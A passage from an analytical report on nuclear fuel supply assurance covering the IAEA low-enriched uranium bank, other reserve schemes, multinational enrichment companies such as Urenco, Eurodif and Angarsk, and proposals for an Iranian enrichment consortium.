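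A country that receives the fuel may use it only in the power station that lost its supply. It may not enrich the uranium further, reprocess the used fuel or pass either to anyone else unless the IAEA agrees. Rauf considers these terms stricter than any exporting country's own controls.

It is hard to tell from the published terms whether exporting countries could block transfers of uranium from the bank. Countries that export uranium often keep a right to approve later transfers, known in the trade as a "flag". A bank full of flagged uranium would be of little use to a country that the flag's holder disliked. The IAEA's secretariat therefore insisted on buying only material free of conditions that conflict with the bank's purpose, though some supplier governments wanted to keep their rights. But the model supply agreement makes the uranium subject to the IAEA's obligations to the countries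 where it originated or was processed.

### The conditions that governments dropped

These rules are much less strict than the 2005 expert group had expected. A country can be eligible without accepting the Additional Protocol or promising to give up enrichment and reprocessing, so it could even be running its own centrifuge plant.

The early proposals had been closer to the experts' view. In September 2005, the United States offered to blend down up to 17 tonnes of surplus HEU to create a fuel reserve for states that gave up enrichment and reprocessing. In June 2006, six countries that sell enrichment (France, Germany, the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and the United States) proposed to stand in for one another when a customer lost its supplier. According to Kessler and Mathews, the customer would have had to have an Additional Protocol in force and forgo sensitive fuel-cycle work.

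The nuclear industry had made renunciation a condition in its own plan a month earlier, and then discussed the plan with possible customers. The World Nuclear Association's *Ensuring Security of Supply in the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, an update of that plan, reports their reactions. Countries considering their first reactors saw the condition as an attempt by a few companies to keep a monopoly. Some concluded that they might need their own technology after all, in case those companies abused their position. The association removed the condition from its conclusions, but an appendix detailing the guarantee still contains it.

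The requirement for an Additional Protocol was also dropped between Britain's first proposal, in 2007, and the version that the board approved in 2011. Harvey, in *From Theory to Reality*, suggests that the Protocol's voluntary status and the resistance of countries such as Egypt explain the change.

Goldschmidt thought this was a mistake. Without the Protocol, the IAEA usually concludes only that a country's declared material has stayed in peaceful use. Inspectors might find an undeclared stock, place it under safeguards, and correctly report that nobody had diverted any declared material, without knowing where the stock came from. The country could still pass the test in the draft Goldschmidt reviewed, and it could also pass today's test if the board had not taken up the matter.

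But a stricter test would have excluded most of the bank's possible customers. For 2006, the IAEA could conclude for only 32 countries that *all* nuclear material was in peaceful use. It reached the weaker conclusion for 121 others with comprehensive safeguards. Many more countries have adopted the Protocol since.

Harvey defends the looser rules by arguing that the bank was meant to make countries comfortable relying on the market. Extra conditions would have kept away the governments its sponsors hoped to attract. This argument is convincing up to a point, but without those conditions the bank can limit latent capability only by persuasion. It could even supply a country that already has centrifuges, and only the supply agreement and the inspectors would then prevent that country from enriching the uranium further for weapons. If the stock averages 4.5% uranium-235, it contains enough feed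 for about 150 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium, by the same arithmetic as in the table of enrichment work above.

### What 90 tonnes covers

The IAEA estimates that its stock is typically enough for one full core of a 1,000-megawatt light-water reactor, or for three reloads, since operators replace only part of the core at a time. The agency also says the stock could power a large city for three years.

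The IAEA sometimes gives the 90 tonnes as the weight of the uranium hexafluoride, but it is closer to the weight of the uranium alone. Each of its cylinders holds nearly 2.3 tonnes of the compound when full, so sixty hold about 137 tonnes. Roughly two-thirds of that weight, or a little over 90 tonnes, is uranium. A reactor that uses 20 to 24 tonnes of enriched uranium a year could run on that for around four years. The agency estimates three reloads of 30 tonnes each, which allows for larger cores and longer intervals between refuellings.

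Producing 90 tonnes at 4.5% takes about 560,000 SWU, or three days' output from the world's enrichment plants at their 2022 capacity. Rauf compared the three reloads in the bank with the more than 380 that the market delivers every year. The stock is deliberately small because suppliers did not want a large reserve that could depress prices, and the IAEA holds as a principle that the bank must not distort the market. The bank can therefore supply one country with one or two reactors, but could do very little for a country with twenty.

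### From hexafluoride to fuel

The bank stores uranium hexafluoride, which a factory must turn into fuel assemblies that fit the particular reactor before it can be used. The enrichment level also has to suit the reactor, and the bank's uranium is enriched to up to 4.95%. In 2015 Rauf suggested stocking three levels (4.95%, 3.2% and 1.6%) so that the bank could provide at least one reload for every reactor design then on the market.

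Uranium hexafluoride still makes sense for a bank that doesn't know who its customer will be. A stock of finished fuel assemblies would have to include a set for each reactor design, which would be expensive, and much of it would probably never be sold.

The customer must still have the bank's enriched uranium made into fuel assemblies, which may be harder than obtaining the uranium. Enriched uranium is close to a standard commodity, so a buyer can switch from one enrichment company to another. Only a few manufacturers know how to make assemblies for a given reactor, and sometimes only the company that built the reactor has a licensed design. If that company's government has cut off the country, the uranium from Kazakhstan cannot be used until another manufacturer develops the fuel.

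Nobody has guaranteed fabrication, the step that turns enriched uranium into reactor fuel. The World Nuclear Association considered a guarantee and judged it too complicated. The British scheme left fabrication as a possible later addition. Harvey, in *The Low-Enriched Uranium Fuel Reserve at Angarsk*, found nothing in the Russian proposal about where or how its uranium would become fuel. One reason is that fabrication carries no proliferation risk of its own, so it interested the governments that paid for these schemes less than it would a customer worried about electricity.

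### The Russian, American, British and industry schemes

In 2007 the IAEA's secretariat sorted guarantees of fuel supply into three levels. The first was the ordinary market. If politics interrupted supply, other enrichment companies would step in, backed by their governments' promise not to stop them. If that failed too, a country could turn to a reserve of uranium. The scheme closely resembled the industry's plan from the year before.

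Russia's reserve at Angarsk belongs to the last level, like the IAEA bank. It holds 120 tonnes of LEU at 2% to 4.95%, about enough for two full reactor cores, and Nuclear Engineering International put its value at roughly $250 million when the parties signed the agreement in March 2010. Russia filled the reserve by the end of that year and pays all its costs, which explains why it opened nine years before the bank in Kazakhstan. The reserve is at a uranium enrichment centre that Russia owns jointly with other countries, but it is legally separate from the centre.

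Only countries without nuclear weapons can use the Angarsk reserve, and again neither renunciation nor the Additional Protocol is required. The Director General decides whether to grant a request and, if so, asks Russia to deliver the uranium to St Petersburg. Ownership passes to the IAEA and then to the customer, who pays the market price. Russia has promised the necessary export licences in advance. But Russia owns and stores the uranium until delivery, and the IAEA could do little but protest if Russia refused to hand it over.

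The American Assured Fuel Supply grew out of the 2005 US offer of surplus highly enriched uranium and became available in August 2011. The United States holds the uranium and applies its usual export conditions. The IAEA has no part in deciding whether to release the fuel, so the reserve is most useful to countries that already trust Washington.

Britain's Nuclear Fuel Assurance relies on a commitment about export licences rather than a stockpile. The IAEA's *Communication dated 19 May 2011 received from the Resident Representative* (2011) includes the model agreement, which a supplier government, a customer government and the IAEA would sign alongside an ordinary commercial contract. The supplier government issues an export licence and promises not to revoke it except to meet its international obligations or its own published export standards. It must suspend the licence whenever the Director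 General cannot confirm that the customer belongs to the NPT and is in good standing on safeguards. Each agreement lasts up to three years.

The exceptions give a supplier wide latitude to stop shipments. International sanctions would count as an obligation, and the model text does not freeze export standards at the date of signature, so a government could presumably publish new ones. Harvey adds that no court could punish a supplier that broke its word. The customer does gain a neutral assessment from the IAEA. If the agency has certified a country's good standing and the supplier still stops the shipment, everyone can see that the reason was political.

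The industry's plan would have gone further by obliging all the remaining enrichment companies to replace a missing supply in equal shares. If the IAEA determined that a contract had stopped for political reasons unconnected with proliferation, it would call on the companies, which wanted payment for keeping capacity available. Kessler and Mathews pointed out that this could be awkward, because a customer could receive one reload from several countries, each with its own rights of consent over what happened to the fuel afterwards. Companies never put the full plan into effect, though governments borrowed much of it for their own schemes.

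| Scheme | Who holds the uranium | Who decides | What could block delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA LEU Bank | The IAEA, in Kazakhstan (90 tonnes) | The IAEA's Director General | A safeguards question before the board, closed transit routes, no available fuel factory |
| Angarsk reserve | Russia (120 tonnes) | The Director General, after which Russia has to deliver | A Russian refusal, a safeguards question, no available fuel factory |
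| American Assured Fuel Supply | The United States (from up to 17 tonnes of HEU) | The US government | US export law or policy |
| UK Nuclear Fuel Assurance | The enrichment company, under a normal contract | The supplier's government, once the IAEA confirms eligibility | Sanctions, the supplier's export standards, a broken promise |
| Industry guarantee (not in effect) | Enrichment companies, then governments | The IAEA | Consent rights of several countries, disputes over who pays |

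In principle, the IAEA bank is the strongest of these reserves, because no single government owns the uranium or has to approve its release. But it depends on Russia more than its designers wanted. A Russian plant enriched nearly half the stock, and the only export route that avoids Russian territory runs through China.

### After the invasion of Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 came closer than any other event to testing these schemes. Russia had the world's largest enrichment industry and sold to utilities across Europe and the United States. Many Western utilities looked for other suppliers, and in 2024 the United States banned imports of Russian enriched uranium but allowed waivers until the end of 2027.

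The utilities managed through ordinary trade. They had time to adjust because they commonly keep stocks, buy from several suppliers and write some flexibility into their contracts. According to the Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), European utilities had made significant progress in moving away from Russian supply but had not finished. World Nuclear News' *US, EU bodies report on nuclear fuel market situation* lists Canada as the largest source of uranium for both American and European utilities in 2025, closely followed by Kazakhstan.

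Enrichment companies responded to the demand. Urenco's order book, which includes orders for the 2040s, grew from €18.7 billion to €21.3 billion during 2025. That December, its American subsidiary started up its third new centrifuge cascade in New Mexico (Urenco, 2025).

For some countries, fabricating fuel assemblies was the harder problem, and a reserve of uranium hexafluoride would not have helped them. Bulgaria, the Czech Republic, Finland, Hungary and Slovakia have Russian-designed reactors and had obtained most of their fuel assemblies from Russia. Several of them turned to Westinghouse, an American company that had already developed fuel for such reactors in Ukraine.

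As of December 2026, no country is known to have drawn on any of the reserves or invoked the British assurance. The operator of the IAEA bank's storage facility told a Kazakh news agency that nobody had requested the uranium since the bank opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*.

The bank went unused in the crisis because most Western buyers did not qualify for it. They were giving up Russian uranium by choice or under their own governments' laws, and being able to find other sellers was enough to make them ineligible. The United States could not have used the IAEA bank in any case, since it is a nuclear-weapon state without a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and the stock would have been too small to make a difference to its large reactor fleet. Few buyers trying to avoid Russian supply would turn to Russia's reserve at Angarsk.

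The market coped as rich, well-connected customers moved away from its largest supplier over several years. This supports the industry's claim that trade provides most of the security a utility needs. The evidence is less relevant to a newcomer with one reactor and one supplier, the kind of country the bank's sponsors had in mind.

### Insurance that nobody has claimed on

Critics said from the start that the bank addressed a need few countries had expressed. In World Nuclear News' *IAEA approves global nuclear fuel bank* (2010), John Ritch, then head of the World Nuclear Association and a former US ambassador to the IAEA, objected that nobody had yet described how other governments would refuse fuel to a country that kept its commitments, yet supply that country through the IAEA.

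Part of this is wrong, or at least out of date, because the IAEA has already bought its uranium and the governments that paid for it do not have to agree again. But Ritch was right that a country could draw on the bank only in narrow circumstances. If one supplier refuses for political reasons, another will normally sell, and the country does not qualify. If every supplier refuses, the most likely cause is suspicion about the country's nuclear programme, and then the board will probably have a safeguards question before it, which also disqualifies the country. That leaves countries that all suppliers refuse for some other reason, such as a war or a coup, and shortages so severe that nobody has uranium to spare. The industry could not name a case in the history of nuclear power in which a break in fuel supply had reduced electricity generation.

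The bank's defenders reply that it can be useful even if no country ever draws on it. The IAEA described it as "designed to be used rarely". Its net cost was also fairly low. Rauf expected at least $130 million of the money to go on buying and delivering the uranium, which doesn't deteriorate and which the agency could resell. A government deciding whether to rely on imports can now tell its parliament that a last-resort supply exists, which gives opponents of a national enrichment plant another argument.

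That reply is sound, but it depends on some government having changed its mind about building an enrichment plant. Insurance against a cut-off should matter most to a government that wants electricity, is nervous about its suppliers and would otherwise consider building centrifuges. Few governments fit all three conditions, because a plant for one or two reactors costs far more than the fuel it replaces. No government is known to have given up such a plant because of the bank. States that seek enrichment for prestige, or for the ability to make weapons material, want a plant or at least a share in one, and Harvey expected them to carry on regardless.

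## Jointly owned enrichment plants: Urenco, Eurodif and Angarsk

A government that wants more than a promise of fuel can buy a share in a company that enriches uranium, and three jointly owned companies have offered this. Urenco has British, Dutch and German owners, and all three countries know how its centrifuges work. Eurodif ran one plant in France and offered its foreign shareholders enriched uranium but no technology. The International Uranium Enrichment Centre at Angarsk, in Siberia, sells shares on much the same terms as Eurodif did, although it has no enrichment plant of its own.

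Shared ownership of an enrichment plant is meant to reassure customers that they will get their fuel and everyone else that the plant won't be used to make weapons, because the partners can watch one another. In 2005 the IAEA expert group wrote that carefully overseeing technology and staff at a company like Urenco, and dividing the expertise among the partners, could "even make a unilateral breakout extremely difficult".

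### Urenco

Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were all working on centrifuges in the 1960s. According to a history by WISE, an anti-nuclear organisation, they declared in November 1968 that they would cooperate, and agreed the following March to form a joint company while each built its own pilot plant. Their ministers signed a treaty in the Dutch town of Almelo on 4 March 1970. In the preamble, printed in English in the Dutch treaty series Tractatenblad (1970), the three governments undertake to follow a common policy on secrecy, to apply international safeguards and to keep any cooperation consistent with their policies against the spread of nuclear weapons.

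The treaty separates political control from commercial management. A Joint Committee of officials from the three governments deals with safeguards, secrecy, exports of technology and enriched uranium, and changes of ownership. According to the *Governance* page on Urenco's website, the committee has no part in day-to-day operations, which an ordinary board of directors manages.

The committee must reach all its decisions by consensus, as the Carnegie Endowment (2013) pointed out when a sale of Urenco shares seemed likely. Each government can therefore block a sale of the company or a transfer of its centrifuges to another country. Germany, for example, could not license the technology to a new partner without British and Dutch approval.

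The German government has the same veto over who gets the technology as the British and Dutch governments, although it owns no shares in Urenco. Those two governments each own a third through holding companies, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, own the remaining third between them.

In 2003 Urenco agreed to move the design and manufacture of its centrifuges into a separate firm, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC), and to sell half of it to the French nuclear group Areva. Areva wanted centrifuges to replace its old gaseous diffusion plant. The deal needed another treaty, signed in Cardiff in July 2005, in which France accepted the principles of the Treaty of Almelo. It also needed clearance from the European Commission, which insisted that the two owners remain competitors in enrichment and not use ETC to exchange commercial secrets. Urenco's *GRI Index 2025* confirms that Urenco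 still owns half of ETC, with Areva's successor Orano as its partner.

Half-ownership of ETC did not give France the right to see how its centrifuges work. The National Academies' *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Centers*, part of a joint study with Russian scientists, describes the centrifuges that ETC supplies to the new French plant as "black boxes" whose technology French personnel cannot access.

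The same rule applies at Urenco's plant in Eunice, New Mexico. Before Urenco could bring classified information about the plant into the United States, the US government had to sign a treaty with the three governments accepting the conditions they had agreed at Almelo. It did so in July 1992. France and the United States already had nuclear weapons and their own enrichment technology, so keeping the designs from them did little to prevent proliferation there. But it protected Urenco's commercial secrets and set a precedent that later buyers would find hard to challenge.

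The arrangement has worked as a business. Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025* gives a capacity of 17.2 million SWU a year, equal to about 28% of world capacity in 2022. The company serves more than 50 customers in over 20 countries, most of which own no part of it.

The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *URENCO enrichment capacity expansion plans* (2026) reports that in January 2025 the plant at Almelo had a capacity of 5.1 million SWU and the plant at Gronau, in Germany, had 3.6 million. Eunice had 4.9 million in 2023, before its expansion began. That leaves somewhat under 4 million of Urenco's total for Capenhurst, in England. Urenco is adding 2.5 million SWU at Almelo, Gronau and Eunice, most of it at Almelo, which should reach about 6.6 million in 2030.

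At Capenhurst, Urenco is instead building a line to enrich uranium up to 19.75% for advanced reactors. The line will start in 2031, and Urenco expects it to produce up to 27 tonnes a year. Uranium this close to the HEU threshold needs little further enrichment for a bomb, but the line poses less proliferation risk in the UK, which already has nuclear weapons, than it would in a state without them.

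### Eurodif

France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Sweden formed Eurodif in 1973 to build one large plant at Tricastin, in southern France. Sweden left the following year, and Iran took its place. The Georges Besse plant began operating in 1979 and could supply about 8 million SWU a year. It used gaseous diffusion, which usually takes 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU. At full output it would have needed more than 2,000 megawatts of electricity, as much as two large reactors generate, and none of the smaller partners could easily have built such a plant alone.

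The partners put up money and bought enriched uranium. They had seats on the board that made the main decisions, but they didn't help to run the plant and saw none of the technology. Only French law governed the plant, and there was no equivalent of Urenco's Joint Committee. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* notes that, under this arrangement, even shareholders on good terms with France knew so little about enrichment that they could hardly judge whether the company should invest in a new technology.

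However, keeping Eurodif's partners ignorant of the enrichment technology helped non-proliferation, and France already had nuclear weapons, so it had no reason to seize the plant to make them. The weakness was that the partners' supply depended entirely on the French government.

### Iran's ten per cent

In 1974 the Shah of Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion to help build the Eurodif plant. In return, Iran could buy a tenth of the output. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment.

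Iran held its stake through Sofidif, a company it owned jointly with France. *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, a report posted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists Sofidif as holding 25% of Eurodif. Iran owned 40% of Sofidif, and therefore 10% of Eurodif. The Shah wanted more, and in 1975 the partners set up a second company, Coredif, to study whether to build another plant of the same type. Iran held 20% of Coredif directly.

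After the 1979 revolution, Iran cancelled the agreement and stopped paying. Ayatollah Khomeini had no interest in nuclear power at first. Iran then wanted its loan back with interest. French companies wanted compensation for the orders Iran had cancelled and went to court to seize the repayments France owed Iran. The dispute lasted more than a decade.

By 1991 Iran wanted nuclear power again. That July its foreign minister, Ali Akbar Velayati, went to Paris to settle the last details, but the talks stalled. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian Request for Uranium Brings Talks With France to a Halt*, two French newspapers reported that Velayati had asked for enriched uranium at the last moment. One of them said the request was awkward because France had just announced that it would join the NPT.

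The two governments settled at the end of the year. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest, and French firms received compensation for their losses, partly through an export insurance company. Iran kept its shares but got no uranium, then or later.

French officials maintained that Iran's enrichment contract had expired in 1990. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) stated that under the agreements of 1991 Iran had "no access to technology and no right to take enriched uranium". Its stake gave it only dividends and, through Sofidif, a part in the work of Eurodif's supervisory board. By then France had stopped paying the dividends because the UN Security Council had frozen the funds of Iran's atomic energy organisation.

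Iranian officials, by contrast, say that Iran had lent the money and owned a tenth of the company, but that France refused when Iran asked for its share of the uranium. Richard Nephew, a former US negotiator with Iran, and Patrick Clawson report in *An "Enrichment Consortium" Is No Panacea for the Iran Nuclear Dilemma* (2025) that these officials still say France gave in to American pressure. The officials conclude that Iran can never again rely entirely on foreign suppliers.

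The French version is stronger for the years up to 1990, because Iran cancelled the contracts itself and the supplier can hardly be blamed for not delivering. The Iranian complaint is stronger for the years after that, when Iran wanted to buy and was still a part-owner, but the French government would not let it. The refusal may have been wise, given what inspectors later found at Natanz, but one can still see why a country would conclude from it that shares in a foreign plant do not guarantee supply. Iran may also have wanted centrifuges for other reasons and found Eurodif a convenient justification.

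Iran's right to uranium came from a contract, and the dispute showed that this could lapse while its shareholding continued. Any similar scheme would have to close this gap. The National Academies thought a treaty forbidding any interruption of supply might reassure part-owners, but that making the guarantee enforceable against the other shareholders would take substantial legal work. It is hard to see who would enforce the guarantee if the host government broke it.

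### Angarsk

Russia's centre grew out of an attempt to bring Iran into a similar arrangement. In late 2005 Moscow proposed that Iran give up enrichment at home and take part in a joint venture in Russia, but Iran refused. In January 2006 President Putin proposed a network of international fuel centres open to any interested country. Russia and Kazakhstan signed an agreement to create the first one in May 2007 and registered the company that September.

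Angarsk was a convenient site because it was the only Russian enrichment plant in a city open to outsiders, did no centrifuge research and, according to its managers, had never made HEU. American diplomats visited in 2009 and saw part of a centrifuge hall. Their cable, the US Embassy in Moscow's *Progress On the Russian International Uranium Enrichment* (2009), is unusually informative about what members were buying.

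The centre had a capital of 26 million roubles, slightly under $1 million. Russia intended to keep 50% plus one share and sell stakes of up to 10% to other countries. Kazakhstan's 10% cost less than $100,000. A year's enrichment for one large reactor costs around $25 million at the price of about $200 per SWU that Urenco reports for the end of 2025, so the stake was closer to a membership fee than an investment. By contrast, Iran had lent or paid nearly $1.2 billion for its 10% of Eurodif.

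Each member of the centre gets a seat on the board, a share of any dividends and priority when it orders enrichment. It also has as many representatives as Russia on a commission that settles disputes, where the IAEA is an observer. Members get no access to the technology. They also get no part of an enrichment plant, because the centre only places orders with Russian plants. The original plan was to sell 500,000 to 600,000 SWU a year, enough for four or five large reactors. If business went well, the centre might one day buy shares in the Angarsk plant.

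Russian officials told the embassy that they saw the project as political rather than commercial. They wanted to show that such arrangements could work, and to include members from outside the former Soviet Union so that the project wouldn't look like a Soviet reunion. In 2007 the head of Russia's atomic agency had announced that five to seven countries were interested. Uzbekistan declined an invitation. The World Nuclear Association's *Russia's Nuclear Fuel Cycle* lists four members in 2026, all former Soviet republics: Russia, Kazakhstan, Ukraine and Armenia.

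It isn't clear whether members of the Angarsk centre must give up enrichment at home. Loukianova reported in *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk* (2008) that the centre's charter requires it. Russia had told the IAEA only that the centre was "oriented chiefly" to states not developing enrichment, in the *Communication received from the Resident Representative of the Russian Federation* (2007). The IAEA's page on the *International Uranium Enrichment Centre* describes access to enrichment without any restriction on national programmes.

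None of the three foreign members has built an enrichment plant, so the difference has not mattered yet. Kazakhstan promised not to build one, but it also had a better deal in a separate, purely commercial enrichment venture with Russia. It owned half of that venture from 2006 until it sold all but one of its shares, according to the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Kazakhstan (almost) pulls out of uranium enrichment join venture with Russia* (2020). Ukraine had considered enriching uranium itself before it joined. Its stake may have made that less attractive, but the cost would have too.

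Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 was the most severe test that any of these companies has faced. Ukraine had taken a 10% stake in the Angarsk centre in 2010, and the plan was for Russian fuel for Ukrainian reactors to contain uranium enriched through the centre. A year after the invasion, Ukraine imposed fifty-year sanctions on the centre, according to BlackSeaNews' database of sanctioned companies. Ukraine's state nuclear operator, Energoatom, says it has completely abandoned Russian nuclear materials and services, and now buys from Urenco. In June 2026 the British government agreed to support those purchases with £210 million over two years, according to Azernews' *European country to supply $280 million worth of enriched uranium to Ukraine*.

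Ukraine has imposed sanctions on the shared enrichment company it partly owns, and gets its uranium from a company in which it has no stake. It left of its own accord before Russia cut it off, but few governments would want to depend on a country that was bombing them for their supply. Iran's and Ukraine's shares were both worth little once relations with the host country had broken down.

| | Urenco | Eurodif | Angarsk centre |
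|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | British and Dutch governments, two German utilities | France, with Belgian, Italian, Spanish and Iranian partners | Russia, with Kazakh, Ukrainian and Armenian partners |
| Host | Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and the United States | France | Russia |
| Who sees the technology | The three founding countries | France | Russia |
| Who can veto a sale of shares or technology | Any of the three founding governments | France, in practice | Russia, while new members also need Kazakhstan's approval |
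| What a partner gets | Plants, technology and profits | Enriched uranium and dividends | Priority orders and dividends |

### The theft from the Netherlands

In 1972 Abdul Qadeer Khan joined an engineering firm in Amsterdam that did research for Urenco's Dutch partner, Ultra-Centrifuge Nederland. The Urenco partners were sharing their centrifuge designs, so the Dutch needed German documents translated, and in 1974 Khan helped translate some about one of the newer centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan at the end of 1975 with what he had learned. Pakistan built its enrichment programme on those designs, and Khan's network later sold them abroad.

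The three governments had a treaty, a common secrecy policy and a committee to supervise exports. These were meant to control what governments and the company did with the technology, and they offered little protection against one employee of a contractor. Sharing made the problem worse because German secrets were now also in Dutch offices, where people had to read and translate them.

A black box plant protects well against this kind of leak. The supplier builds the centrifuges elsewhere, and only its own people may see inside them. Local staff can handle the uranium cylinders, power supply and accounts without learning how to make a rotor or a bearing. Eurodif and Angarsk went further by keeping the whole plant in the country that already had the technology, and no comparable theft from either is known.

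Black boxes protect a design only at the plant where they are installed. People elsewhere still have to develop and manufacture the machines, and Khan worked in that part of the industry. Even if Urenco had built only black box plants abroad in 1974, the documents would still have been in Amsterdam. ETC now concentrates development and manufacturing in one company, which should make the designs easier to guard. But the National Academies expected that ETC might open factories in France and the United States with its own staff, and each new site increases the number of people who know the secrets.

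### If the host keeps the plant

A host that wanted a bomb could also expel the foreign staff and run the plant itself. Black boxes do much less to prevent this, because using centrifuges that are already running requires control of the valves, the power and the uranium, but not knowledge of how to build the machines. Without the manufacturer's help, the new operators would struggle to replace broken machines, and re-piping the cascades would be risky. Those difficulties would matter over several years, but a plant with a stock of reactor-grade LEU could make enough material for a bomb within days.

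The supplier could make this harder by sending its own operators along with its centrifuges, so that nobody local knew how to run the plant. But then the host would get few skilled jobs and little experience, which are among the reasons a country wants a plant. The supplier's staff might also try to disable the machines before they left, if they had enough warning and the host let them leave.

Multinational staff can still provide a warning, because expelling engineers from several countries would signal that something is wrong. It would also offend all of those countries at once. That would make some governments hesitate, but it would not stop one that had already decided to accept the consequences, and the engineers could be in danger. Nephew and Clawson warn that a host heading for a bomb could take foreign inspectors hostage and use them as human shields. They advise assessing the number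 and quality of the centrifuges as if the government could seize them, whoever is in charge of them at the start. They were writing about proposals for a consortium in Iran, but the advice would apply to any host.

No host has ever seized a jointly owned enrichment plant, but this offers limited reassurance because Britain, France, Russia and the United States already have nuclear weapons. Germany and the Netherlands are more informative cases because they have none. The Dutch plant at Almelo has a capacity of 5.1 million SWU a year, enough to produce more than 900 significant quantities of highly enriched uranium annually from natural uranium, or two or three a day. In technical terms, the Netherlands therefore has a very large latent capability, which Urenco's treaty has not reduced.

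Few people worry about this, because Urenco's partners were already allies, as Argentina pointed out in 2005. The Joint Committee probably adds some trust by giving Britain and Germany a close view of what the Dutch are doing. Black box operation is also untested in any country where seizure would matter. Urenco's technology has run that way only in France and the United States, though the idea has since come up for Saudi Arabia.

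Putting every shared plant in a nuclear-armed country, as Eurodif did with its plant, avoids the risk that partners will steal from it or that the host will seize it to build a first bomb. But the partners then depend on one of the governments whose control over fuel already worried them.

Germany tried to get round this in 2007 by proposing an enrichment plant on extraterritorial ground. A country would hand over administration of a piece of land to the IAEA, much as a host country gives up some of its authority over the headquarters of an international organisation. A group of countries would then build a black box plant there and run it commercially under the agency's supervision. Customers would no longer depend on a single supplier government, and the host would have no legal claim to the plant.

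The German proposal for an international enrichment site was the closest anyone had come in decades to the international ownership that Acheson and Lilienthal had wanted, but the site was never built. Russian officials told the American embassy in 2009 that the IAEA had received their own plan for a fuel reserve at Angarsk much better than the German proposal, and that the agency's main worries were liability, physical protection and cost. An international enrichment site would have made all three worries more serious. The IAEA has no soldiers, so the host country's police and army would have had to guard the plant, and they would also have been best placed to seize it.

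## Proposals for a joint enrichment plant with Iran

Governments and scholars have proposed a shared enrichment plant for Iran at least six times since 2005, and nobody has built one. The proposals differed over who would own and run the plant, but the main dispute was nearly always about where it would be. Iran offered foreigners a part in enrichment on its own territory, while Russia, and later the United States, wanted the plant in another country.

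### Offers from Tehran and Moscow, 2005–2006

In 2005 Iran was negotiating with Britain, France and Germany, having agreed the previous November to suspend its enrichment work. According to Responsible Statecraft's June 2025 article *What exactly is 'shared uranium enrichment' anyway?*, Hassan Rouhani, then Iran's chief nuclear negotiator, offered to share enrichment technology with other Persian Gulf states. In September 2005 Iran's new president made a broader offer, telling the UN General Assembly that foreign companies and governments could become partners in enriching uranium in Iran (Ahmadinejad, 2005, *President of the Islamic Republic of Iran Dr. Mahmood Ahmadinejad speech*). The partners could even be American, according to a United Nations summary of his press conference.

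The proposals would not have required Iran to stop any of its nuclear work. Ahmadinejad argued that Iran could not depend on foreign fuel, because suppliers had often suspended contracts for political reasons and no binding international agreement guaranteed delivery. Iran's stake in Eurodif, which had brought it no uranium, was an obvious example. Foreign partners at an Iranian plant would have seen the work up close, but the centrifuges would have stayed in Iran. Under Rouhani's offer, Iran's neighbours might also have learned to enrich uranium.

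Russia proposed instead that Iran give up enrichment at home and become part-owner of a centrifuge plant on Russian soil and under Russian control. According to Arms Control Today, the plant would have enriched uranium hexafluoride made in Iran, so Iran could have kept conversion, the step before enrichment. The United States backed the plan.

Russia restated the offer in a diplomatic note on 24 December 2005. The next day an Iranian spokesman denied receiving it, and said Iran would look favourably on any plan that recognised its right to enrich uranium on its own soil. The Taipei Times (2005) reported that European diplomats regarded that position as a rejection.

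Russia and Iran kept talking after the IAEA's board voted on 4 February 2006 to report Iran to the UN Security Council and Iran announced that it would start enriching. On 6 February a Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Kislyak, said that the joint venture was possible only if Iran resumed its moratorium, according to RFE/RL's *Russia Says Uranium Enrichment With Iran Possible* (2006). On 28 February Iran's foreign minister, Manouchehr Mottaki, said that Iran would not stop enriching even if it accepted the offer, according to RFE/RL's *Russia, Iran Discuss Nuclear Proposal* (2006). On those terms the Russian plant would have added to Iran's enrichment instead of replacing it.

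In March diplomats described a Russian compromise that would let Iran do some research if it refrained from industrial-scale enrichment for seven to nine years. Washington refused to let Iran run even a small cascade, which it thought would teach Iran how to make bomb material, according to PBS News Hour's *U.S. Rejects Russian Plan to Allow Iran to Enrich Some Uranium* (2006).

In April 2006, an Iranian envoy claimed that Iran and Russia had a basic agreement on a joint enrichment plant, without saying whether the plant would replace enrichment in Iran. A month later, Arbatov (2006), a Russian arms control specialist, wrote that Russia still did not have Iran's consent. Iran proposed an international consortium again in 2008, but Western governments showed little interest because they opposed any enrichment on Iranian soil.

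### A regional consortium, 2023–2025

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers left Iran in control of its enrichment plants but capped enrichment at 3.67% uranium-235. President Trump withdrew the United States from the deal in May 2018, and Iran later began enriching to 60%.

In 2023 the physicist Frank von Hippel and Seyed Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian negotiator, both at Princeton University, proposed in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Middle Eastern countries form an enrichment consortium. Von Hippel told Responsible Statecraft that the proposal was modelled on Urenco and on Argentina and Brazil's arrangement to inspect each other's nuclear sites. Experts from each member country would visit the others' facilities, and the governments would jointly make any decision that might affect proliferation, so Iran would lose sole control of its programme.

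A later version from the Princeton group would also have ended enrichment on Iranian soil. Iranian factories would make the centrifuges, and Iranian technicians would run the plant in a partner country. Iran would have no enrichment plant on its territory to seize, but its centrifuge factories would stay open and could equip a secret plant.

Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, raised the consortium idea in talks with the United States in Oman on 11 May 2025. Sharifi (2025) reported in *Iran Pitches Enrichment Consortium To Save Nuclear Program* that the members would be Iran, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, possibly with American involvement. Iran would enrich uranium only to the low levels that power reactors need and supply it to the Arab members. Those countries, and perhaps the United States, would keep permanent representatives at the site.

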